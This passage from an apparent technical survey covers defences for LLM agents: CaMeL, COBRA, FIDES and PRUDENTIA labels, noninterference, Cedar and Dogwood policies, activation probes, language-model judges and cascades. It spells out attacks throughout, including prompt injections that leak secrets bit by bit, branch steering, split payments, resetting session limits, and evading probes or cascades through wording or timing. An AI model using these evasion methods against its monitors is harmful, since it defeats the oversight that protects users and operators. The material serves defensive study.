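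Software that only tracks where data goes misses this leak. In one of Dongol's examples, the monitor blocks any value computed from private data from being sent. An injection makes the quarantined model's answer depend on the user's private notes. The plan then branches on that answer and sends the attacker a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. Both numbers are constants in the plan, so the monitor lets them through, and the attacker learns one bit about the notes.

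Tracking branches as well is easy to get wrong. CaMeL can block a message sent directly from a branch that depends on a secret, but *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps in it. One involves skipped assignments. Suppose a variable starts out true, and the program sets it to false only if a secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the assignment, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

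The other gap is in the loop that retries failed programs, because CaMeL runs this loop outside the code it tracks. Whether the security policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. If the secret is a balance and each attempt halves the range of possible values, 20 attempts can identify one balance among 1,048,576.

### Branch steering and COBRA

Agents that work through a screen, mouse and keyboard need plans with many branches, because nobody knows in advance what a page will look like. More branches give outsiders more chances to choose which one the agent takes. In a branch-steering attack, someone who controls part of a page, such as a review or a listing, changes what the agent observes so that it takes a harmful branch already in its plan. The attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction. The term comes from the work on CaMeL-NOVA, a version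 of CaMeL for desktop agents.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) argue that computer-use agents need data-flow integrity as well as control-flow integrity, meaning that outcomes must stay within what the user authorised even when they depend on untrusted data. In their system, COBRA, a privileged model writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. Another model call then limits which sites and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. Both steps happen before the agent reads anything untrusted.

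Ordinary software then runs the program, with a quarantined model reading the screen. A software proxy compares every outgoing web request and tool call with the limits of the current branch. COBRA checks requests instead of clicks because a click's effect depends on the page. Limits add up as the program enters nested branches, and a branch's permissions end when the program leaves it. If the task needs a sensitive value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA prompts the user for it before committing to the plan.

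In the invoice example, the automatic branch might allow only payments under $500 to accounts on file, and the other branch might allow only a message to the manager. A forged page then couldn't cause an automatic payment of $900. But the two $450 bills would still go through, because COBRA doesn't verify that a branch's condition is true or count a program's permitted requests.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks with 199 attack cases in nine suites, each aimed at one protection. They ran every suite twice, once with the full system and once with the relevant protection removed. The full system blocked all 199 attacks. Without the relevant protection, 174 succeeded:

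| Protection removed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Limits on the values in a web request | 26 of 26 |
| Limits on the site or operation that a request addresses | 24 of 24 |
| Checks on tool calls | 10 of 15 |
| Shared limits for web requests and tool calls | 72 of 72 |
| Rules on which sources may supply a sensitive value | 18 of 33 |
| Detection of changes to approved descriptions | 4 of 5 |
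| Separation of planning from reading | 6 of 9 |
| Expiry of permissions when a branch ends | 10 of 10 |
| Limits that add up across nested branches | 4 of 5 |

These results show that every protection is needed for the attacks designed to test it. They do not measure how often attacks defeat an ordinary agent, but 74 of the cases can also run on other systems. A reactive agent failed in 67 of them and CaMeL-NOVA in 65, so committing to a plan barely helped against these attacks. In another benchmark, OS-Harm, it stopped all 51 attacks that tried to make the agent act outside its plan.

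The 0% rate covers only attacks written by the defence's own developers, and it depends on the limits being correct. When Zingrillo and colleagues compared the generated limits with hand-written ones in 30 cases, 28 were correct, one blocked a legitimate operation and one allowed an unauthorised operation. The system also wrongly blocked four of 138 runs that contained no attack.

COBRA also needs a description of each website's operations. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. On the WASP benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused an allowed site succeeded when COBRA had no descriptions. With descriptions, it blocked those 14 and the five that involved other sites. Two more attacks depended on the meaning of free text in a permitted field, which the proxy does not evaluate. The proxy also can't check a value that isn't in the request. If a checkout request lists only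 item numbers, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement might display a false one.

### Labels that follow the data

COBRA writes new limits for each plan, whereas information-flow control uses general rules about where data came from and who may see it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps: labeling all incoming data, carrying the labels through to everything derived from it, and checking the labels before each tool call.

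An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label can mark it as public or secret, or list the people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is labeled untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. The inbox holds a message from Priya with unpublished sales figures and a message from Marco, who would like to know them. Once the agent has read both, the possible readers of anything it writes are:

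{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent can't send Marco a reply without asking, even if nobody is attacking it. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply without asking.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules to check an agent's tool calls. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the agent decided on it, and chose its important arguments, without having read untrusted data. The permitted-flow rule allows an agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. Tools that only look something up may run freely.

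These rules quickly become restrictive, because labels only get stricter as an agent reads more. In a reactive agent, a single email from a stranger makes every later decision untrusted, so every later consequential call fails the trusted-action rule. The set of permitted readers also shrinks, and after a few messages it may contain only the user. Even in the fixed invoice program, the amount is untrusted because it comes from a supplier's document, so a strict rule on the payment tool would block genuine bills along with forged ones.

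### Blocked actions and human approvals

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which slows the spread of labels with a version of the dual-model pattern. Its planner still chooses calls one at a time, but it receives only the names of variables that hold untrusted text, so its context stays trusted. When the planner needs information from a variable, it can have a quarantined model extract that information in a fixed format, such as a date.

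This works well for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent, meaning that the same sequence of calls and the same final response are correct whatever the data contains. Forwarding the latest invoice to an accountant is an example. Carrying out the tasks on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the planner has to read the list. It can open the variable that holds the list, but its context then becomes untrusted and its later consequential calls fail the check.

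The system can block a call that fails the check or ask a person to approve it. Blocking every such call means the agent completes fewer tasks, but if the system always asks, people get tired of the requests and may stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure both how many approvals an agent needs and how many tasks it completes without any.

The PRUDENTIA agent adds two features to FIDES. First, its planner has access to the labels and rules, so it can look for a route that needs no approval, and it must justify opening a variable before doing so. Second, the agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which relabels the text as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals.

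The table gives results on the AgentDojo tasks with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The approval counts are totals over all the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Reactive with labels, asks only when a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
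| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA mainly increased the number of tasks that need no approval. With the newer o4-mini, it mainly reduced the number of approvals, from 36.8 for FIDES to 19.2. With no limit on approvals, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than PRUDENTIA on o4-mini, 75.7% against 73.2%. On WASP, whose tasks are all data-independent, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and resisted every attack.

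Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants. They counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop any that came from an attack. This assumption matters more for endorsement than for approval, because an approval decision covers one call, whereas a user who endorses an email after skimming it lets the agent act on anything hidden inside.

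The labels also depend on judgments about sources. Microsoft has added experimental support for them to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. Data from public code repositories is labeled public and untrusted, and data from private ones is labeled private and trusted. An agent that has read both can't post to a public page without review, which prevents a known attack in which a stranger's public request gets the agent to reveal private code. But if an employee copies a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the text is then labeled trusted.

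### Noninterference in the LLMbda calculus

Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality guarantee for FIDES that covers values an agent copies or computes from secrets, but not what its choice of branch reveals. Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. In LLMbda, every value and every conversation with a model has a label. The interpreter also tracks retry loops and any code a model writes during a run, and it stops the run if code in a secret branch would add to a public conversation.

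The property is called noninterference. It requires that if two runs differ only in input data that an observer's label doesn't allow her to see, the results she can see look the same in both. For secrecy, this means that secrets don't affect public results, and for integrity, that untrusted data doesn't affect results labelled as trusted.

Language models are random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of results. It must also allow for runs that never finish or that the interpreter stops, which means that the probabilities of the visible results may add up to less than 1. Let μ₀(r) and μ₁(r) be the probabilities of a visible result r in the two cases. The theorem guarantees a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that for every r

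μ₀(r) ≤ ω(r) and μ₁(r) ≤ ω(r)

If both programs always finish, μ₀ and μ₁ must be identical. Otherwise, the differences between μ₀ and μ₁, summed over all visible results, total at most the sum of the two programs' probabilities of not finishing. If each program fails to finish 10% of the time, that total is at most 20 percentage points, and no single result can be more than 10 points likelier under one program than under the other.

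Garby and colleagues find ω by defining a second way to run programs, which replaces any computation on hidden data with a dummy value as soon as it begins. Both cases then behave identically, because they differ only in what the dummy replaces. Each visible result is also at least as likely as before, because a skipped computation can't get stuck.

The theorem applies to every program in the language, and Lean, a proof checker, has verified it. It assumes that developers label data sources correctly, and it protects an action only if the tool checks labels before acting. The theorem does not cover what an observer learns from whether a run finishes, and the language has no notion of time. It also models tools and data sources as part of the program, whereas a real bank or website is outside the program.

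Practical agents need exceptions to noninterference, as the blocked invoice payments showed. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` command, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't cause secrets to leak, whatever the attacker writes. The theorem does not limit other harm from trusting the wrong data.

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both were cases of outcome manipulation, in which the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing `endorse` blocked this attack but also some legitimate tasks, and the task completion rate without attacks fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. About two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that no sensible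 plan for the task would contain, so they tested the agent's planning more than its labels.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference also rules out disclosures that the user wants. If Alice tells her assistant to send her availability to anyone who requests a meeting, she intends her private calendar to affect messages to strangers. Dongol therefore proposes relative security, which compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

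An agent leaks a pair of possible secrets if an attacker can send it some input and tell from its messages which of the two it holds. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also leaks every pair that it leaks. This standard allows an injection that makes the assistant send the calendar, since the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting, but it rules out one that makes the assistant send a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

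The comparison can miss a larger leak, because the reference agent may receive a different input for each pair of secrets. Suppose the reference agent's plan reads a guess at a secret number and replies only whether the guess is right. Guessing either of two numbers is enough to tell them apart, so an injected agent that sends the whole number counts as relatively secure, even though the reference agent would need many guesses to reveal as much. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, that rejects this case.

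Under the main theorem, an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. If the plan revokes the sending tool only after the agent reads an email and then a secret, an injection in the email can send the secret before the tool is revoked. Revoking the tool between the two reads protects that secret but not private data already in the agent's memory.

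The theorem assumes that every tool call and every read passes through the monitor, and that an attacker can't see refusals. It also assumes that each injection the model follows triggers at most one call, and that when the model follows injections doesn't depend on the secrets or on what the monitor refused. The attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing, and a difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak. If an agent runs indefinitely, the model must eventually stop following injections. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes by the planner, or tools such as search engines whose reply depends on the query.

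Relative security also covers only leaks, so it allows an injected payment that reveals nothing. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* adds a corresponding condition for actions, called relative integrity. It requires that, for anything an attacker makes the agent do, some input would make the reference agent do the same. An agent that obeys the AgentDojo bill described earlier, and pays the attacker as well, fails this test. But if text in an invoice changes only the payee, the agent passes, because the reference agent would pay whoever the invoice named. This is outcome manipulation again. The remedy is a better plan, such as the one in the invoice program, which pays only accounts on file.

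Revoking tools also guarantees relative integrity under similar assumptions, but an agent that loses its payment tool when it opens an invoice can't pay legitimate bills either. The comparison doesn't reflect this drawback because the reference agent loses the tool too. A list of approved payees is less drastic and blocks payments to anyone else, but it doesn't prevent a second payment to an approved supplier.

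An agent can pass both tests and still have a serious flaw in a model's judgment. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* gives the example of a support desk where a quarantined model decides whether an email contains the customer's credential. If the model accepts one persuasive email for every customer, a stranger can obtain anyone's order details. Each disclosure passes both tests, because the reference agent would have made the same disclosure to someone who knew that customer's credential. A stricter property, relative robustness, rules out this flaw. For this plan, it holds exactly when the model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials.

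The flaw also occurs in practice. In recorded runs of Tensor Trust, a game in which players write prompts to guard an access code, one 18-character input got past 43 defences that *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* selected as examples. Each defence relied on a model to decide whether the access code was right. The support desk can avoid this flaw by having the model only copy the credential out of the email and having ordinary code compare it with the one on file. The agent then has relative robustness whatever the model outputs. The invoice program divides the work in the same way, since the model reads the amount and ordinary code compares it with $500.

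## Monitors with fixed control flow

The support desk's comparison of credentials is part of the agent's own plan. A monitor checks the agent's actions from outside, so even an agent that has gone wrong can do only what the monitor allows. The auditor has to examine the monitor instead of the agent, to confirm that it checks every action and that its checks are right.

### Anderson's three requirements

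In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of permitted uses. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

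The operating systems of the time did not meet this standard. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware confined each program to its own memory, but it stopped checking whenever the operating system, GCOS III, acted on a program's behalf. Counting GCOS III as part of the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson also rejected attempted break-ins as a substitute for analysis, because a system's security is still unknown after a team of testers fails to get in.

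Simple control flow helps with the third requirement. If a monitor has few branches, limited loops and no memory of earlier requests, a person or a solver can check everything it might do. Code length alone is a poor guide to how easy a system is to audit, though. The code for a language model's forward pass fits on half a page, but an auditor would also have to analyse billions of weights.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching

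Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which policies a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. Let p(σ) be the monitor's test of a run σ. The policy must meet three conditions:

- A program satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for each of its runs.
- If p is false for a partial run, it stays false however the run continues.
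- If p is false for a run, it is already false at some finite point in that run.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. One example is the policy that the invoice agent never pays out more than $25,000, which the monitor can enforce by refusing the payment that would cross the limit. The policy that every valid invoice is eventually paid fails the third condition, because an invoice unpaid today might be paid tomorrow. A 30-day deadline would make it a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop the agent still couldn't make the payment.

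A policy that payment times must reveal nothing about the bank balance fails the first condition because, as with constant-time code, no single run can show a violation. A monitor can only enforce a stricter policy in its place. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which also blocks harmless messages.

These limits apply to monitors that know only the steps taken so far. Someone who has the program's text can reason about runs that haven't happened, and a scaffold with fixed control flow provides that text.

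Monitors for safety properties can need very little memory and computation. The ban on sending needs two states, one for before the agent reads a file and one for after. *Agentproof* (2026) compiles rules of this kind for agents, such as that a certain tool must never run, into tables. Checking each new event then takes one table lookup per rule, however long the run has been. Schneider also showed that several monitors in series enforce all their policies together, so an auditor can examine them one at a time.

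### Four kinds of monitor

Developers use the word "monitor" for components that differ greatly in how much an auditor can prove about them.

| Monitor | What it reads | Do its steps depend on the input? | What an auditor can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules over tool calls | Tool name, arguments, user's identity, sometimes earlier calls | Yes, within known limits | Exactly which calls it allows | Harm that those fields don't reveal |
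| Probe or small classifier | Activations or text | Usually not, for text of a given length | Its cost, and that it applied its formula | Cases unlike its training examples |
| One call to a language-model judge | Text, with a policy in plain language | Mainly in the length of the answer | A maximum cost | Facts outside the text, and text that misleads it |
| Investigating agent | Whatever it decides to open | Yes, at every step | Limits on its tools and number of steps | Anything it doesn't think to check |

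### Cedar, a policy language without general loops

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes policies that permit or forbid an action by a certain user on a certain resource under stated conditions. The engine allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does, regardless of the order of the policies.

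A policy for the invoice agent might look like this, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PayInvoice",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount < 50000 &&
  ["hale", "orr", "voss"].contains(context.input.payee)
};
```

The payment tool looks up the account for each payee, so the agent never supplies an account number.

Evaluation always ends because a policy is a finite expression with no general loops. The engine replaces each part with its value until only true or false is left. Most operations take constant time, and those that search a set, such as `contains`, take time proportional to the set's size. Which steps run still depends on the request. A request for $600 fails the second comparison, so the engine never checks the payee. In the terms of the earlier table, Cedar policies are therefore fixed programs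 but not data-oblivious ones.

Cutler and colleagues modelled the language in Lean and proved that it denies by default and that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. They found several bugs while working on the proofs. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, so the proofs don't cover that code directly, much as proofs about cryptographic source code don't cover the compiled program. The team tests the Rust engine by comparing its outputs with the Lean model's on random inputs.

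An auditor should also check how Cedar handles errors, because the engine ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). This is harmless for a permit policy, but if a forbid policy causes an error by reading a missing field, the engine may allow a request that the policy was meant to block. A validator catches most such mistakes before deployment by checking policies against a list of the available fields, but it is optional.

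### Comparing two policies over all requests

Suppose a colleague changes `<` to `<=` in the $500 test. To find out what difference this makes, Cedar's analysis tool turns the old and new policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, which searches for a request r such that

Old(r) ≠ New(r)

In this case the solver can return a request to pay exactly $500.00 to an approved payee, on which the two policies disagree. If the policies agree on every possible request, the solver proves it. Testing could not prove this because there are far too many requests to try.

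No tool can answer this question for every pair of ordinary programs. Cedar's designers made it answerable for Cedar policies by leaving out features that make analysis hard. For example, a policy can multiply a number by a constant but not by another field. As a result, the analysis never misses a difference or reports a false one. Cutler and colleagues found that a query took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

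People often misjudge the effect of an edit. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that denies bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the denial applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The new rule allows a discount on 73 units, which the old rule blocked, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. The solver reports that the new policy is more permissive.

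The solver cannot check whether either policy is what the firm wanted. AWS lets customers describe a rule in ordinary language and have a model translate it into Cedar. The automatic checks would catch a policy that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, since no request could satisfy it, but they would miss a limit of $5,000 where whoever wrote the rule meant $500.

### Cedar at the gateway

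AWS released Cedar policies for AgentCore, its service for running agents, in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The policies apply at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. It also leaves a tool off the model's tool list if the policies would always deny it.

This arrangement partly meets Anderson's requirements. The policies sit outside the agent, so an injected instruction can't rewrite them, and they are short enough to analyse. But the gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also has a command line that can reach the bank directly, the monitor isn't always invoked.

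The auditor also needs to know where each field comes from. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. A rule about the quantity limits what the model can request, but does not check that the number is true.

The invoice policy has the same weakness. Suppose Hale, an approved supplier, bills the firm $480 for forty boxes of paper and delivers none. The agent's request contains the payee `hale` and the amount 48000, as it would if the paper had arrived. Cedar makes the same decision on identical requests, so any policy that uses only these fields must allow both payments or refuse both.

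Data inside a database raises a similar problem. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent that prepares US tax returns and must apply the rule that only half the cost of a business meal is deductible. A filter on tool calls can read the agent's database query but generally can't determine which receipts contributed to each expense. DAPLab's software rewrites the query so that the database checks the rule while running the query. In the group's example, this increases the query's running time from 100 to 100.11 milliseconds.

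### Policies that remember earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request on its own. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents whose tasks depend on the order of actions. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that looks up one customer's account and then transfers money to a different account number, where each call is acceptable by itself.

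In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent has already done. The invoice firm could use it to cap the total paid to one supplier in 24 hours, which would block the second half of a $900 bill split into two. The firm could also require that the warehouse system confirmed the delivery in an earlier call. That would stop Hale's bill for the missing paper if the warehouse record is correct.

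Memory makes the policies harder to analyse. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's solver can't analyse a set of policies that uses the new conditions, and that evaluation time can depend on the length of the event log. It also describes an easy mistake, which is to cap transfers at $5,000 by adding up completed transfers. If an agent submits three transfers of $2,000 at once, all three pass because none has completed when the policy checks them. Adding up requests instead of responses would block the third.

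According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can look back over at most 24 hours of history, so a supplier who sends the two halves of a bill two days apart would get past the cap. Each history belongs to one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent that can start new sessions can therefore reset its own limits, which is a reason to have the scaffold assign the identifiers.

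Other systems combine rules with learned judgment. *Sapien* (2026) describes a language for specifying permitted sequences of tool calls, where each new call must keep the run within one of those sequences. A policy author can also write a condition in plain language, which a language-model classifier evaluates. Similarly, AgentCore has supported Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content filters, alongside Cedar rules since June 2026, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). An auditor can still verify when such a check runs, but can't tell from the policy what it will decide.

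### Probes, and the limits of auditing them

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To train one, researchers run the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest kind computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations for a token, and training sets the weights w and the number b. The monitor raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. For a model with 3,584 activations per token at the chosen layer, the probe does 3,584 multiplications for every token, whatever the text is about.

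Because the control flow is fixed, an auditor can check that the probe ran on every token, that it used the approved weights, and that each score follows from the formula. But she can't tell from the formula whether a score of 0.8 indicates danger. The probe learned the boundary between harmful and harmless in training, and she can find out how accurate that boundary is only by testing it on examples. The results may not hold for inputs unlike the ones she tested.

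This limit remains even when the rule is readable. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds probes from a few logic gates. Their inputs come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Each feature counts as on or off, and the probe combines a few of them with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. The most accurate type used 3.8 features and 3.5 gates on average. A probe with four features has only 16 possible inputs, so an auditor can write out its decision for every one.

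Suppose such a probe flags a message as spam if an "offer" feature is on anywhere in it, unless a "personal name" feature is on at the last word. An auditor can see from the gates that a spammer could evade the probe by ending the message with a name, but not whether the "offer" feature comes on for every offer or whether its label is accurate. The labels are machine-written and sometimes wrong, and Spanioli and David warn that faulty features can cause errors even when the circuit is correct.

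Across 24 classification tasks, these small probes were right 80.49% of the time, compared with 81.66% for a classifier that used all 16,384 features at one layer and 83.84% for the best probes on raw activations. The small probes could read every layer and token, though, while the others read only the last token at one layer. With the same restriction, the small probes scored 74.02%. They did well when the answer depended on which concepts appeared, as with spam, but trailed the 16,384-feature classifier by 5.58 points when it depended on how two pieces of text were related, as it would in checking whether an invoice matches an order. A server running 1,000 of these probes at once kept 97–98% of its usual throughput, but Spanioli and David haven't tested them on live agents.

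### A probe for cyber misuse

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a larger probe to detect when users of Reflection AI's Beam model ask for help with cyberattacks, or when the model gives it. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and keeps a running summary of the conversation in a fixed-size state. It does the same amount of computation for each new token, however long the conversation is.

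The team compared the probe with general-purpose language models that judged each part of a conversation in one call. They set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful parts and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, one of the language models, detected 72.7% of harmful parts.

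These figures measure agreement with another language model, whose slower, more elaborate judging process supplied both the training and test labels. The probe had learned from more than a million of those labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The test also left out parts that the judging process couldn't settle, which probably include some of the hardest cases.

The judges had some advantages on other data. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while the judge Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 assessed whole sessions instead of monitoring continuously. In a test on isolated requests, all three judges did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

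Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had beaten Beam's existing safeguards. The probe reduced the estimated rate of successful, undetected attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%, but it missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attacker devised the attacks without feedback from the probe, so the results don't show how well it would detect attacks refined against it. The team also hasn't tested the probe against a model that tries to evade monitoring.

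A probe that always does the same arithmetic can still cause varying delays, because it has to share a machine with the model. When the probe ran on the model's own processors with 64 users, it reduced throughput by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running it on a dedicated extra processor cut the throughput loss to 0.6%.

### Judges and investigating agents

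A single call to a language-model judge also has fairly predictable control flow. If the judge must output a score from 0 to 100, it makes one pass over the text and writes a few tokens. But its policy and the text it judges arrive in the same prompt, so an attacker can include arguments or instructions to the judge in that text. The judge's answers may also vary between runs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) averages five samples per score for some of its judges.

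The same benchmark calculates a judge's cost from the tokens it reads and writes, so the cost depends heavily on how much history the judge rereads. In a run of 100 messages of 500 tokens each, a judge that reads each message once reads 50,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole conversation after every message, it reads 2,525,000.

Judges can also fail at checks that ordinary code would do better. DAPLab gave two leading models the meal-deduction rule, a database query and its results, and asked whether the query broke the rule. Half the queries did. Accuracy did not exceed 50% in any setting, and GPT 5.5 reached 50% by rejecting every query. Each check took seconds. The test used only ten queries per setting, and DAPLab was promoting its own alternative, but a rule about numbers and categories is an obvious candidate for code.

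A designer can give a judge more structure by fixing its questions. Alfano and colleagues' labelling process takes each part of a conversation through a fixed, loop-free graph of questions about the cyber policy. If the model is unsure of an answer, the process moves to a more specific question or follows both branches, and it assigns a label only if all reachable outcomes agree. An auditor can list every path through the graph, although a model still answers each question.

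An investigating agent chooses its own questions. Given Hale's bill, it might open the warehouse records, find no delivery, and then check whether earlier bills had the same problem. It could find this fraud without anyone having written a rule for it. But the agent is a reactive loop, so any document it opens could contain an injected instruction to approve the payment or look elsewhere. Read-only tools and a step limit restrict the damage it can do, but they don't ensure that it looks in the right place.

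Attack testing provides some evidence that this freedom is valuable. Alfano and colleagues built an agent that tries to elicit harmful behaviour from Beam and can change tactics, undo steps and start again. It succeeded on 84 of 100 objectives within 256 queries per objective. An established method that repeatedly refines its prompts succeeded on 54. An agent searching for evidence of fraud might benefit in the same way, but the experiment didn't test that.

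### Cascades

Since judges use far more compute than probes, developers often combine them in a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute decides whether a more demanding one runs. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) formally defines a cascade as a series of stages that each either give an answer or pass the case on, except the last, which must answer. A cascade therefore always ends, and it never uses more compute than running every stage would.

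In one common design, the judge reviews only what the probe flags, and the monitor raises an alert only if both agree. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. The probe detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, while the judge's rates are 90% and 2%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Monitor | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Judge calls |
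|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 950 | 49,950 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 900 | 19,980 | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade | 855 | 999 | 50,900 |

The cascade avoids about 95% of the judge calls and nearly all the false alarms, but it catches fewer harmful requests than either monitor alone. *Agentic Security* (2026) derives the multiplication rule behind these figures and warns that the independence assumption often fails. If both stages use models from the same family, they tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the judge confirms every false alarm the probe raises, so the second stage adds only cost and delay.

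Another design sends a language-model judge only the cases that the probe is unsure about. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), these are the cases whose probe scores fall between t − δ and t + δ, where t is the probe's threshold. Widening this band reduces errors up to a point, after which sending more cases to the judge increases them. Most of the error bars overlap, so the measurements don't firmly establish which combination is best.

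This design relies on the lightweight first check having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested it on disguised harmful text. With a narrow band, a cascade sent only 6% of the samples to the second stage, because the first stage was often confident and wrong. Widening the band sent 55% to the second stage and raised F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 33 points, but it also removed most of the saving in second-stage computation for this kind of text.

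A developer can certify a cascade statistically if its stages and thresholds are fixed. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) runs the chosen cascade on a set of held-out queries and counts the wrong answers that each stage accepts. The developer deploys the cascade only if every stage is within its error limit. These limits don't cover answers that the system returns when no stage is confident, so an auditor should ask how often the system returns such answers.

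The method of calibration also matters. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tested five cascades of language-model judges against a target of keeping a reliability guarantee at least 90% of the time. The cascades kept it 91–95% of the time with a two-step calibration at each stage, but only 64–76% of the time with a simpler calibration.

Cascades also make a monitor's timing depend on its input. If the probe in the example takes 1 millisecond and the judge takes 2 seconds, the average check takes about 103 milliseconds, but a flagged request takes 2,001. Someone who times the responses can tell whether the probe flagged her text. She can then reword an attack until the delay disappears, which means the attack has got past the probe. She could also send many suspicious but harmless requests to make the judge run every time, at the provider's expense.

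Running the judge on every request would remove the difference but take about 20 times as many judge calls. The provider could instead hold every response for 2 seconds, which keeps the saving in computation but makes all users wait. Even this may not hide everything. As with the shared prompt cache, if the judge shares processors with other work, requests queued behind a flagged one will finish later.

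## What an auditor can check when control flow is fixed

A monitor allows or blocks one call at a time while the agent works. Before the run, an auditor also wants to know what the agent could do, whether that fits the firm's rules, and whether to approve it. After the run, she wants to know what the agent did and whether the program that ran was the one she approved.

### Listing the possible actions

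A program with k independent yes-or-no branches in a row has up to 2^k paths. Forty branches fit on a page or two of code and allow about 1.1 trillion paths. Software that examined a million paths a second would need almost 13 days to check them all. In the invoice program, each invoice ends in a payment or no payment, so a folder of 50 invoices allows 2^50 paths, which would take the same software about 36 years.

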